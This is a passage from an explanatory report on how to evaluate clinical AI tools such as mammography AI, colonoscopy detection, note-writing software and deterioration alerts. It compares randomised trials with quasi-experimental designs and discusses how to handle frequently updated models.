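All four studies found more cancers with AI, so that result probably does not depend on the design. Recalls, however, rose in both trials and fell in both non-randomised studies. A difference as large as the one between the Swedish and German recall results would occur by chance alone about one time in 30.

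Bias is one possible explanation. Danish radiologists may have become more selective for other reasons, and the German weighting may not have fully balanced radiologists who recall many women against those who recall few. The software could also explain it. The German product warns radiologists only after they have judged an examination normal, and its "normal" tag may discourage needless recalls. The partly automated strategy changed recalls in ordinary mammography but not in three-dimensional mammography (tomosynthesis), so recall rates depend on how and where a programme uses AI. A trial of the German product in Germany would be needed to separate the effects of bias and workflow.

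The studies also differ in which cancers AI found. In situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, made up 23 of the 76 extra cancers (30%) in Sweden and about 60% in Germany. If that difference is real, Swedish women gained more from each extra detection. Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine interval cancers after two to three years of follow-up, which would allow a comparison on this more important outcome.

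### Colonoscopy in trials and in routine use

Randomised trials of colonoscopy AI have mostly found that it raises adenoma detection, while some studies of routine use have found little or no gain. In its evaluation, the Veterans Health Administration randomised facilities and then let endoscopists use the AI as they liked. Detection rose by 4.9 percentage points relative to the control facilities, so the AI can improve detection in ordinary practice. This result suggests that neither bias in the routine-use studies nor artificial conditions in the trials fully explains the difference in findings.

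The same published figures allow a rough within-study comparison. An analyst who had seen only the facilities with AI would have estimated a gain of 4.2 points, from 50.7% before to 54.9% afterwards. The control facilities' rate fell by 0.7 points over the same period, so this before-and-after estimate was 0.7 points too low. Before-and-after comparison is the weakest design, but it came close to the right answer here because little else changed.

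A before-and-after comparison would have been misleading at the four Polish centres in the deskilling study. Detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than in earlier examinations, but 2.9 points higher than in unassisted examinations from the same later months. Chance could explain either difference, but the two comparisons give estimates of the AI's effect with opposite signs.

A study can also seem biased because it measures a different effect from the trials. Most trials compare examinations with the software on and off. A study of routine use often estimates the effect of having the software available, which is smaller if endoscopists leave it off for many procedures.

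The endoscopists differ too. A few teams, probably keen on the technology and good at using it, ran most of the gastroenterology trials that Han and colleagues reviewed. In Melbourne, the two endoscopists who used the AI for every procedure already had very high detection rates, so they had less room to improve than most doctors.

The trials themselves could exaggerate the benefit. Endoscopists know whether the software is on and may search harder when it is. If deskilling is real, it would also lower detection in a trial's control group, and randomisation cannot correct that.

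Of these explanations, incomplete use and differences between endoscopists seem the most likely reasons why a routine-use study finds no effect, and hospitals can check both. They could use logs of when the software was on to see how often doctors used it, and each endoscopist's detection rate from earlier years to see how much room there was for improvement.

### Note-writing software and burnout

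Neither design measures burnout well in studies of note-writing software. Olson and colleagues surveyed 263 clinicians before and after they began using such software, and the proportion who reported burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, a drop of 13 percentage points that would be remarkable for any workplace intervention.

Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the fall the software caused. Clinicians are most likely to volunteer for help with their notes when work is going badly, so part of the fall may be regression to the mean.

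A randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues supplies the missing comparison. Physicians received one of two products or carried on as before, and only one product clearly reduced the time they spent on notes. This result is much more modest than the survey's, but the two do not contradict each other. Doctors can be relieved that they no longer have to type during a consultation, even if checking the draft takes as long as writing the note used to. Because the two products had different effects, an unbiased estimate for one may be wrong for the other.

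The University of Wisconsin's preparations for its own trial show how a before-and-after figure can mislead. Afshar and colleagues found that 20 clinicians spent 0.35 fewer hours a day on notes (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.64) in the last two weeks of the preparatory phase than in the first two. During those months the team revised its training materials, improved technical support and repaired a faulty note template. If clinicians were already using the software in the first two weeks, the figure measures how much they improved with practice and support, which could be much more or less than the effect of having the software at all.

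The main trial could provide a proper within-study comparison at almost no extra cost. Clinicians receive the software in randomly ordered waves. An analyst could therefore estimate its effect from each wave's change after launch alone, as a before-and-after study would, and compare that with the randomised estimate, which also uses the clinicians still waiting. The software, survey and people would be the same in both.

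Even that comparison would miss one kind of bias. Clinicians know whether they have the software, and those who like it may report less burnout than they feel. The users' answers go into both estimates, so this bias would affect both equally, and the two designs could agree while both being wrong. Objective measures such as time logged in the record avoid this problem, although they are a less direct measure of how doctors feel.

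### How to test an alert

For alerts, the pairs in earlier sections all compare results from separate studies. Neither the Welsh discontinuity study nor the US trial of kidney alerts found a clear reduction in deaths, but two imprecise null results can agree even if one is biased. Kaiser's follow-up calls appeared to help less in the later trial than at the 25% risk threshold, but the trial enrolled lower-risk patients, so the gap need not come from bias.

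A within-study comparison would remove these ambiguities. A health system could choose wards at random to display a deterioration alert and run it in silent mode on the rest, with a threshold of 60 everywhere. Two teams would then estimate the alert's effect on patients who score exactly 60:

1. The trial team compares patients just above 60 on the display wards with patients just above 60 on the silent wards.
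2. The discontinuity team sees only the display wards, and compares patients just above 60 with those just below.

The second team should choose its bandwidth and main outcome before anyone shows it the trial's result.

Patients just above 60 on the display wards appear in both estimates and cancel out, which leaves

error = death rate at 60 with alerts hidden − death rate at 60 projected from patients just below it

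If 30% of patients at the threshold die on the silent wards, but the line fitted to lower-scoring patients on the display wards reaches 28%, the discontinuity estimate makes the alerts look 2 percentage points worse than they are. One likely cause is spillover, where the alerts also change care for patients who never trigger one. The silent wards also provide a placebo test, because a jump in deaths at a score of 60 on those wards would suggest that something other than the alerts changes care at that score.

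The teams could test more designs on the same data. They could ignore the silent wards to get a before-and-after estimate, and replace them with wards in another health system to get a difference-in-differences estimate.

The main obstacle is the number of patients needed. To measure the discontinuity design's error to within 2 percentage points, at a death rate of 30%, the teams would need about 16,000 patients just above the threshold on the silent wards and as many just below it on the display wards. If one admission in 20 falls within the bandwidth, split evenly between the two sides, the comparison would need about 1.3 million admissions in total, and more if death rates vary between wards. Few health systems could manage this alone, so it is more realistic to pool several smaller comparisons, as Chaplin and colleagues did.

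The teams should also compare their estimates within groups of patients, such as older and younger people. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) describes methods that search automatically for groups in which a trial and an observational study give different results. If the discontinuity estimate is 3 points too high for patients over 75 and 3 points too low for an equal number of younger patients, the overall error is zero, but the overall estimate would mislead a hospital that treats mostly older people.

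## Does fast-changing software need these designs?

By the time a trial of a deterioration alert reports its results, the vendor may have replaced the model. Some researchers conclude that trials are a poor fit for software that changes so quickly. In its strongest form, the argument has five steps:

1. Randomised trials take years.
2. The software changes in the meantime.
3. A result for one version does not apply to the next.
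4. Quasi-experiments are faster and cheaper.
5. Hospitals should therefore use quasi-experiments instead of trials.

The conclusion does not follow even if all four premises are true. If a trial of version 1 reveals nothing about version 2, neither does a quasi-experiment on version 1. The argument works only if a quasi-experiment can finish before hospitals replace the version being studied and a trial cannot.

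### Where the argument comes from

Researchers who evaluated health apps raised the problem before clinical AI was common. In 2015, David Mohr and colleagues objected that trials required developers to freeze an app, which locked in its faults and often left the tested version out of date by the time results appeared. They still wanted randomised trials, but proposed testing the principle behind an app while developers kept improving it.

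Mobile health researchers also developed the micro-randomised study, which randomises the same person many times, for example by letting chance decide each day whether a phone sends a reminder to exercise. *Artificial intelligence needs better health systems to reduce inequalities* (van Kessel, Carter and colleagues, 2026) recommends it as one of several designs for AI. Joshi and colleagues suggest a safe form of it for clinical AI, because they doubt that even flexible trials will keep up with the technology. The design suits outcomes that respond within hours, such as whether a nurse checks a patient. It is a poor way to measure survival, because most patients would have some of the AI's alerts shown and others hidden.

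Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025) reported the conclusions of a JAMA summit on medical AI in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*. They consider it impractical to rely on trials by default, "at least as currently conducted", because developers produce so many tools and each might need several trials to cover its uses. They suggest faster trials inside the medical record and the quick randomised comparisons that other industries use to test websites. For tools already in use, they recommend training hospitals to run randomised stepped-wedge roll-outs or non-randomised interrupted time series.

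Fosset and colleagues state the first three premises more forcefully, and call conventional trials "ill-suited" to clinical AI. But they too mainly recommend randomised designs: pragmatic trials, which test a tool in ordinary care with few restrictions on who takes part, and adaptive platform trials, which can add and drop versions of a tool during the trial. They cite a successful stepped-wedge trial by Manz and colleagues, in which combining machine-learning predictions of mortality with prompts to clinicians led to more conversations about goals of care with high-risk cancer patients. Both papers criticise slow trials, but neither argues for giving up randomisation.

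### How long a trial has to take

According to Fosset and colleagues, a trial typically takes at least a year to complete, and often several years from design to publication. Trials that use a hospital's existing records and staff can be much shorter.

NYU Langone Health in New York began randomising its own alerts, reminders and phone calls in 2018. Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones (2019), in *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing*, report that the hospital completed ten such projects in a year, with a support team that cost less than $350,000 annually. Four of them were:

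| What the hospital tested | Size | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three new versions of an alert about smoking | 15,353 office visits | 4 weeks | The version that mentioned billing worked best |
| A new version of a flu vaccination alert | 1,028 hospital stays | 3 months | No difference in acceptance |
| Phone calls after discharge | 3,267 patients | 3 months, plus 1 for follow-up | No difference in 30-day use of acute care |
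| Community health workers for high-risk emergency patients | 2,314 patients | 6 months | No difference in use of acute care |

The hospital did not have enough staff to phone every discharged patient, so it called those with odd medical record numbers. A record number is unlikely to be related to a patient's health, although this method is not strictly random. The study also did not withhold any calls that the hospital had enough staff to make.

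Short trials also let a team correct its mistakes. In the flu project, the team randomised patients, and almost every nurse saw both versions of the alert, so in the smoking project it randomised whole practices instead. The flu result prompted technical changes to the alert, such as suppressing it in areas where staff perform procedures. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* (2025) reports that alerts then fell from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day, with no drop in vaccination orders.

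Rapid randomized trials can also test prediction models. NYU Langone's *Rapid Randomized Controlled Trial Lab* lists a trial of a COVID-19 model in which showing clinicians their patients' risk scores was safe but did not shorten hospital stays.

These examples do not show that every trial can be quick, because NYU Langone chooses projects with many patients, routinely collected data and outcomes that appear within days or weeks. Horwitz and colleagues say that whether a clinical intervention is itself safe or effective should be tested in a proper clinical trial. A smoking alert can change prescriptions within a month, but most hospitals would need far longer to find out whether a sepsis alert saves lives.

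The number of patients a trial needs also depends on the size of the effect. *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* (Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes a UCLA trial of an ordinary alert, with no AI, that discouraged doctors from repeating a diabetes blood test within 30 days. The record system randomised each patient when a doctor started the order. The trial enrolled 333 patients in three months, and doctors signed 10% of orders with the alert and 65% without it. A difference of 55 percentage points is easy to detect with that many patients, but detecting a fall in mortality from 30% to 24% would take about 1,700.

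Setting up UCLA's system and running this first trial took about 340 hours of staff time, and later trials should take less. Epic has also added a standard function that randomises patients, users or visits without custom code, although it cannot balance the groups by characteristics such as age.

*Development to implementation to evaluation* (Morrison, Overley and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial of a machine-learning algorithm, for which Emory Healthcare in Atlanta used Epic's standard tools. The algorithm uses five vital signs to sort sepsis patients into four groups. Earlier analyses suggested that one group survives more often with balanced fluids than with ordinary saline. The system randomises patients in that group, and in one arm an alert suggests balanced fluids whenever a clinician orders saline. The trial started at six hospitals in June 2024 and had randomised 2,012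 patients by the time of the report, despite a five-month pause during a national fluid shortage. Morrison and colleagues do not report whether the alert improved survival.

Ethical approval can take longer than enrolment. Review boards at NYU and UCLA classed these projects as quality improvement, so the hospitals did not need each patient's consent. Emory's board approved the trial there as research and waived consent. Angus and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether evaluating a newly deployed AI tool counts as research. A board may reasonably be stricter about hiding an alert that could save a life than about hiding a reminder not to repeat a blood test.

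Publication adds further delay. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled all the patients in their Kenyan trial in 12 weeks, from April to July 2025, but the results appeared in June 2026. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026), and OpenAI had released newer models by the time the results appeared. Peer review would delay a quasi-experiment too, but a hospital that runs its own trial or quasi-experiment can act on the result before it is published.

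### Whether quasi-experiments are faster

The Stanford alert study needed 22 months of patients and used only about a tenth of them, and its estimate was still imprecise. A discontinuity design discards patients far from the threshold, so it usually takes longer than a trial to collect enough data. Suppose each hospital admits 1,000 patients a month to wards like the invented one:

| Design | Admissions needed | Time at one hospital | Time at ten hospitals |
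|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 17,000 | 17 months | Under 2 months |
| Regression discontinuity | 136,000 | Over 11 years | Almost 14 months |

For this comparison, frequent updates are a reason to randomise. If the vendor replaces the model every year, ten hospitals could finish the trial before the next version arrives, but they could not finish the discontinuity study in that time.

Quasi-experiments can be faster than trials when the data already exist. If hospitals have used the same version for several years, an analyst may be able to estimate its effect within weeks, while a trial would still have to enrol patients. But this advantage is greatest for software that has not changed. When a new version goes live, there are no past outcomes to analyse, so researchers using either design have to wait for new data.

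Before-and-after studies use every patient, so they can reach a precise estimate sooner than a discontinuity study. Frequent updates still weaken them, because each new version needs its own "before" and "after" periods. If the software is updated every six months, an analyst cannot separate the effect of a version launched in October from the effect of winter.

Measuring 30-day survival takes at least 30 days under any design. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests monitoring how well a model predicts five-day survival as an early warning that its accuracy has declined. An evaluation could also use early outcomes, but a tool that only postpones deaths by a week would look better than it is.

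The evidence on cost is mixed. Van Kessel and colleagues say target trial emulation is faster and cheaper than a prospective trial. Angus and colleagues caution that quasi-experiments often need extra data, such as details of how each site uses the tool, and considerable statistical expertise. They also quote Robert Califf, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who doubted that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. Hospitals without the staff to run a trial may well be unable to run a good quasi-experiment either.

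### Randomising while things change

Fosset and colleagues warn that a long trial would face "catastrophic confounding" if medical practice changed while it was under way. Their example is the 2016 revision of the definition of sepsis, which put more emphasis on organ failure. The phrase is too strong, because such a change would affect both arms on the same day.

Suppose an alert prevents one death in five, and a new definition limits the diagnosis to sicker patients halfway through the trial:

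| Period | Deaths with the alert | Deaths without it | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 16% | 20% | −4 |
| New definition | 24% | 30% | −6 |
| Whole trial, equal numbers in each period | 20% | 25% | −5 |

The trial's estimate is an average over two definitions, which makes it harder to interpret, but the comparison is still fair unless the alert itself changes which patients staff diagnose with sepsis. Suppose a hospital without a trial launched the alert on the day the definition changed. Its recorded death rate would rise from 20% to 24%, and a simple before-and-after study would make the alert appear to increase deaths.

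An adaptive platform trial also allows for software changes. One protocol covers the whole programme, and each new version joins as an extra arm. If version 1.1 joins in July, analysts should compare its patients only with those randomised to other arms from July onwards. Adding control patients from the spring would increase the sample but bring back the problems of a before-and-after study. But every extra arm leaves fewer patients for the others, and the hospital has to run several versions at once, which a vendor may not allow.

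A model can also change the outcomes that hospitals use to judge it. Suppose 30 of every 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without treatment, and staff who see the alerts prevent six of those cases. The proportion of alerts that appear correct falls from 30% to 24%, although the model is as accurate as before. An engineer who sees the drop might retrain the model unnecessarily. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) proposes a correction that separates the model's effect on treatment from the treatment's effect on the outcome. In simulations, this correction recovered the model's true accuracy.

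Hiding the alerts for a randomly chosen group provides the same information more directly, since 30% of flagged patients in that group would deteriorate. A hospital could do this during the first few weeks of use of each new version.

### What an old trial can reveal about a new model

The premise that results do not carry over is only partly true. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, show how data from a finished trial can limit the possible effect of a model that was not in it. They assume that a patient's outcome Y depends on the patient's characteristics X, the model's output A, the model's performance M, and chance:

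Y = f(A, X, M, chance)

The output is either an alert or no alert. Performance, such as overall accuracy, is in the formula because clinicians may respond better to a model they trust. Three further assumptions make it possible to learn about a new model:

- If two models give the same output for a patient, the better-performing one does not lead to a worse outcome.
- Patients with no alert do equally well whichever model is running, and as well as they would with no model.
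- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum, such as 0% and 100% survival.

The analyst considers each type of patient in turn and looks for a trial arm in which similar patients had the output that the new model would give:

| New model's output | Output for similar patients in the trial | Survival with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | No alert | The same as in the trial |
| Alert | Alert from an equally accurate model | The same as in the trial |
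| Alert | Alert from a less accurate model | At least as high as in the trial |
| Alert | Alert from a more accurate model | No higher than in the trial |
| Alert | Never an alert | Anything from 0% to 100% |

Averaging over all patients gives a lower and an upper bound on survival with the new model.

Chen and Oberst illustrate this with a simulated trial of two models and a control arm. There are four equally common types of patient, here called A to D, with type A the most likely to develop the disease. Clinicians already watch type A patients closely, so alerts help them much less than the others. The formulas in the paper give these results for a very large trial:

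| Model | Types that trigger alerts | Accuracy | True survival | Bounds from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model (control arm) | None | – | 30.0% | – |
| Trial model 1 | B | 42.5% | 43.6% | – |
| Trial model 2 | C and D | 37.5% | 56.9% | – |
| New model P | B, C and D | 47.5% | 71.1% | 70.4% to 82.5% |
| New model Q | A and B | 62.5% | 48.1% | 36.1% to 62.5% |

Type A patients get no alert under model P, so 30% of them survive, as in the trial. For the other three types, model P gives the same alerts as a less accurate trial model, so survival is at least 94.25%, 83.75% and 73.75%. Averaging the four figures gives a lower bound of 70.4% for survival under model P. This is well above survival with either trial model, so the hospital could adopt model P without another trial if the assumptions hold.

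Model Q is the most accurate model, but it is much worse for patients than model P because it uses alerts on type A patients. The bounds on survival with model Q are wide because nobody in the trial saw an alert for a type A patient. These bounds include the 56.9% survival with trial model 2, so the hospital could not tell whether switching from that model to model Q would help.

Testing two models makes the bounds much narrower. If the trial had included only model 1, there would be no data on alerts for types C and D, and the bounds for model P would run from 31.1% to 82.5%. A second model also allows a check on the assumptions, because patients for whom neither model gives an alert should do equally well in both arms. If they do not, clinicians may be treating the absence of an alert from one model as a sign that the patient is safe.

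The method is more useful when an alert's threshold rises than when it falls. If the threshold rises from 60 to 70, the trial already includes patients above 70 with alerts and patients below 70 without them. But if it falls to 50, the trial has no data on alerts for patients who scored between 50 and 60, because none of them triggered one. A discontinuity study at 60 could help fill that gap, at least for patients who score just under 60.

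Chen and Oberst acknowledge that their bounds are pessimistic, that a single number may not capture how well a model performs for different groups, and that the method still needs an initial trial. The method also requires patients and treatments to stay much the same. If a new antibiotic halves deaths from sepsis, then regardless of the model, the old trial's survival rates no longer apply.

### Which software actually changes

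Some clinical AI hardly changes. Emory's algorithm compares vital signs with fixed reference values, and the Welsh kidney alert follows a fixed rule. Trial results for a locked tool can still become outdated as patients and treatments change, but this usually happens more slowly than software updates.

Other models change only when the vendor or hospital retrains them, and each version has a number and a release date. Platform trials, Chen and Oberst's bounds, and Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues' proposed adaptive discontinuity design are intended for these models. If an update changes the output for only a few patients, most of the earlier evidence still applies.

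The argument applies best to language-model tools. A supplier may replace the underlying model without telling the hospital or renaming the product. Even without an update, the same question can produce different answers. Van Kessel and colleagues criticise evaluations that generate only one answer to each question and so miss this variation. Fosset and colleagues limit their framework to predictive models and say that language models need more than it provides. Chen and Oberst's method would also work poorly, because two versions rarely write exactly the same advice about a patient, so a trial of one would contain few outputs that match the other's.

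Unannounced updates cause problems for every design, but more for some than for others. A trial that randomises clinicians throughout the year still gives a fair estimate of the tool's average effect over that year. In a before-and-after study, an unannounced improvement to the model in month six could be mistaken for clinicians learning to use the tool. Hospitals can avoid much of this confusion by requiring the supplier to keep the version fixed during a study, or at least to report the date of every change.

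### What regulators ask for

The manufacturer of an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA, describing which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without new applications. In an example from Fosset and colleagues, the plan for a sepsis model allows engineers to recalibrate its risk estimates if the new version passes checks that include seven days in silent mode. A change to the model's basic architecture would fall outside the plan.

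Such checks can show that the predictions are still accurate, but a week in silent mode cannot show that patients do better. The plans therefore speed up updates, but it still takes just as long to gather evidence that the updates benefit patients.

Official guidance also allows non-randomised studies. FDA guidance from 2017 allowed device manufacturers to submit evidence from routine care if the data were relevant and reliable. NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on treatments and technologies, published a framework for such evidence in 2022. NICE prefers randomised trials for estimating effects, and advises researchers who cannot use one to emulate a target trial.

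### Evaluating a tool more than once

A single evaluation is indeed not enough for software that keeps changing, but this is as true for a hospital that started with a quasi-experiment as for one that started with a trial.

Fosset and colleagues propose matching each new evaluation to the problem that prompts it. If a model's calibration slips slightly and patients' outcomes do not change, the hospital keeps monitoring. If accuracy falls in a way that could harm a vulnerable group, they suggest a stepped-wedge trial of the corrected model, with accuracy and a patient outcome as the main measures. After a major failure, or a change in how doctors define the disease, the hospital should pause the tool and run a full trial before using it again.

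Hospitals could not feasibly test every update for its effect on deaths. Suppose mortality among alerted patients is 24% with the current version and 22% with the next. Detecting that difference would take about 7,000 alerted patients in each arm, or some 140,000 admissions on the invented ward, and a discontinuity study would need even more. For a minor update, a hospital can realistically check which patients would gain or lose an alert, then randomise the launch across wards for a few weeks to see whether staff still respond to alerts. It can save larger studies of mortality for versions that alert staff to very different patients or require staff to do something new.
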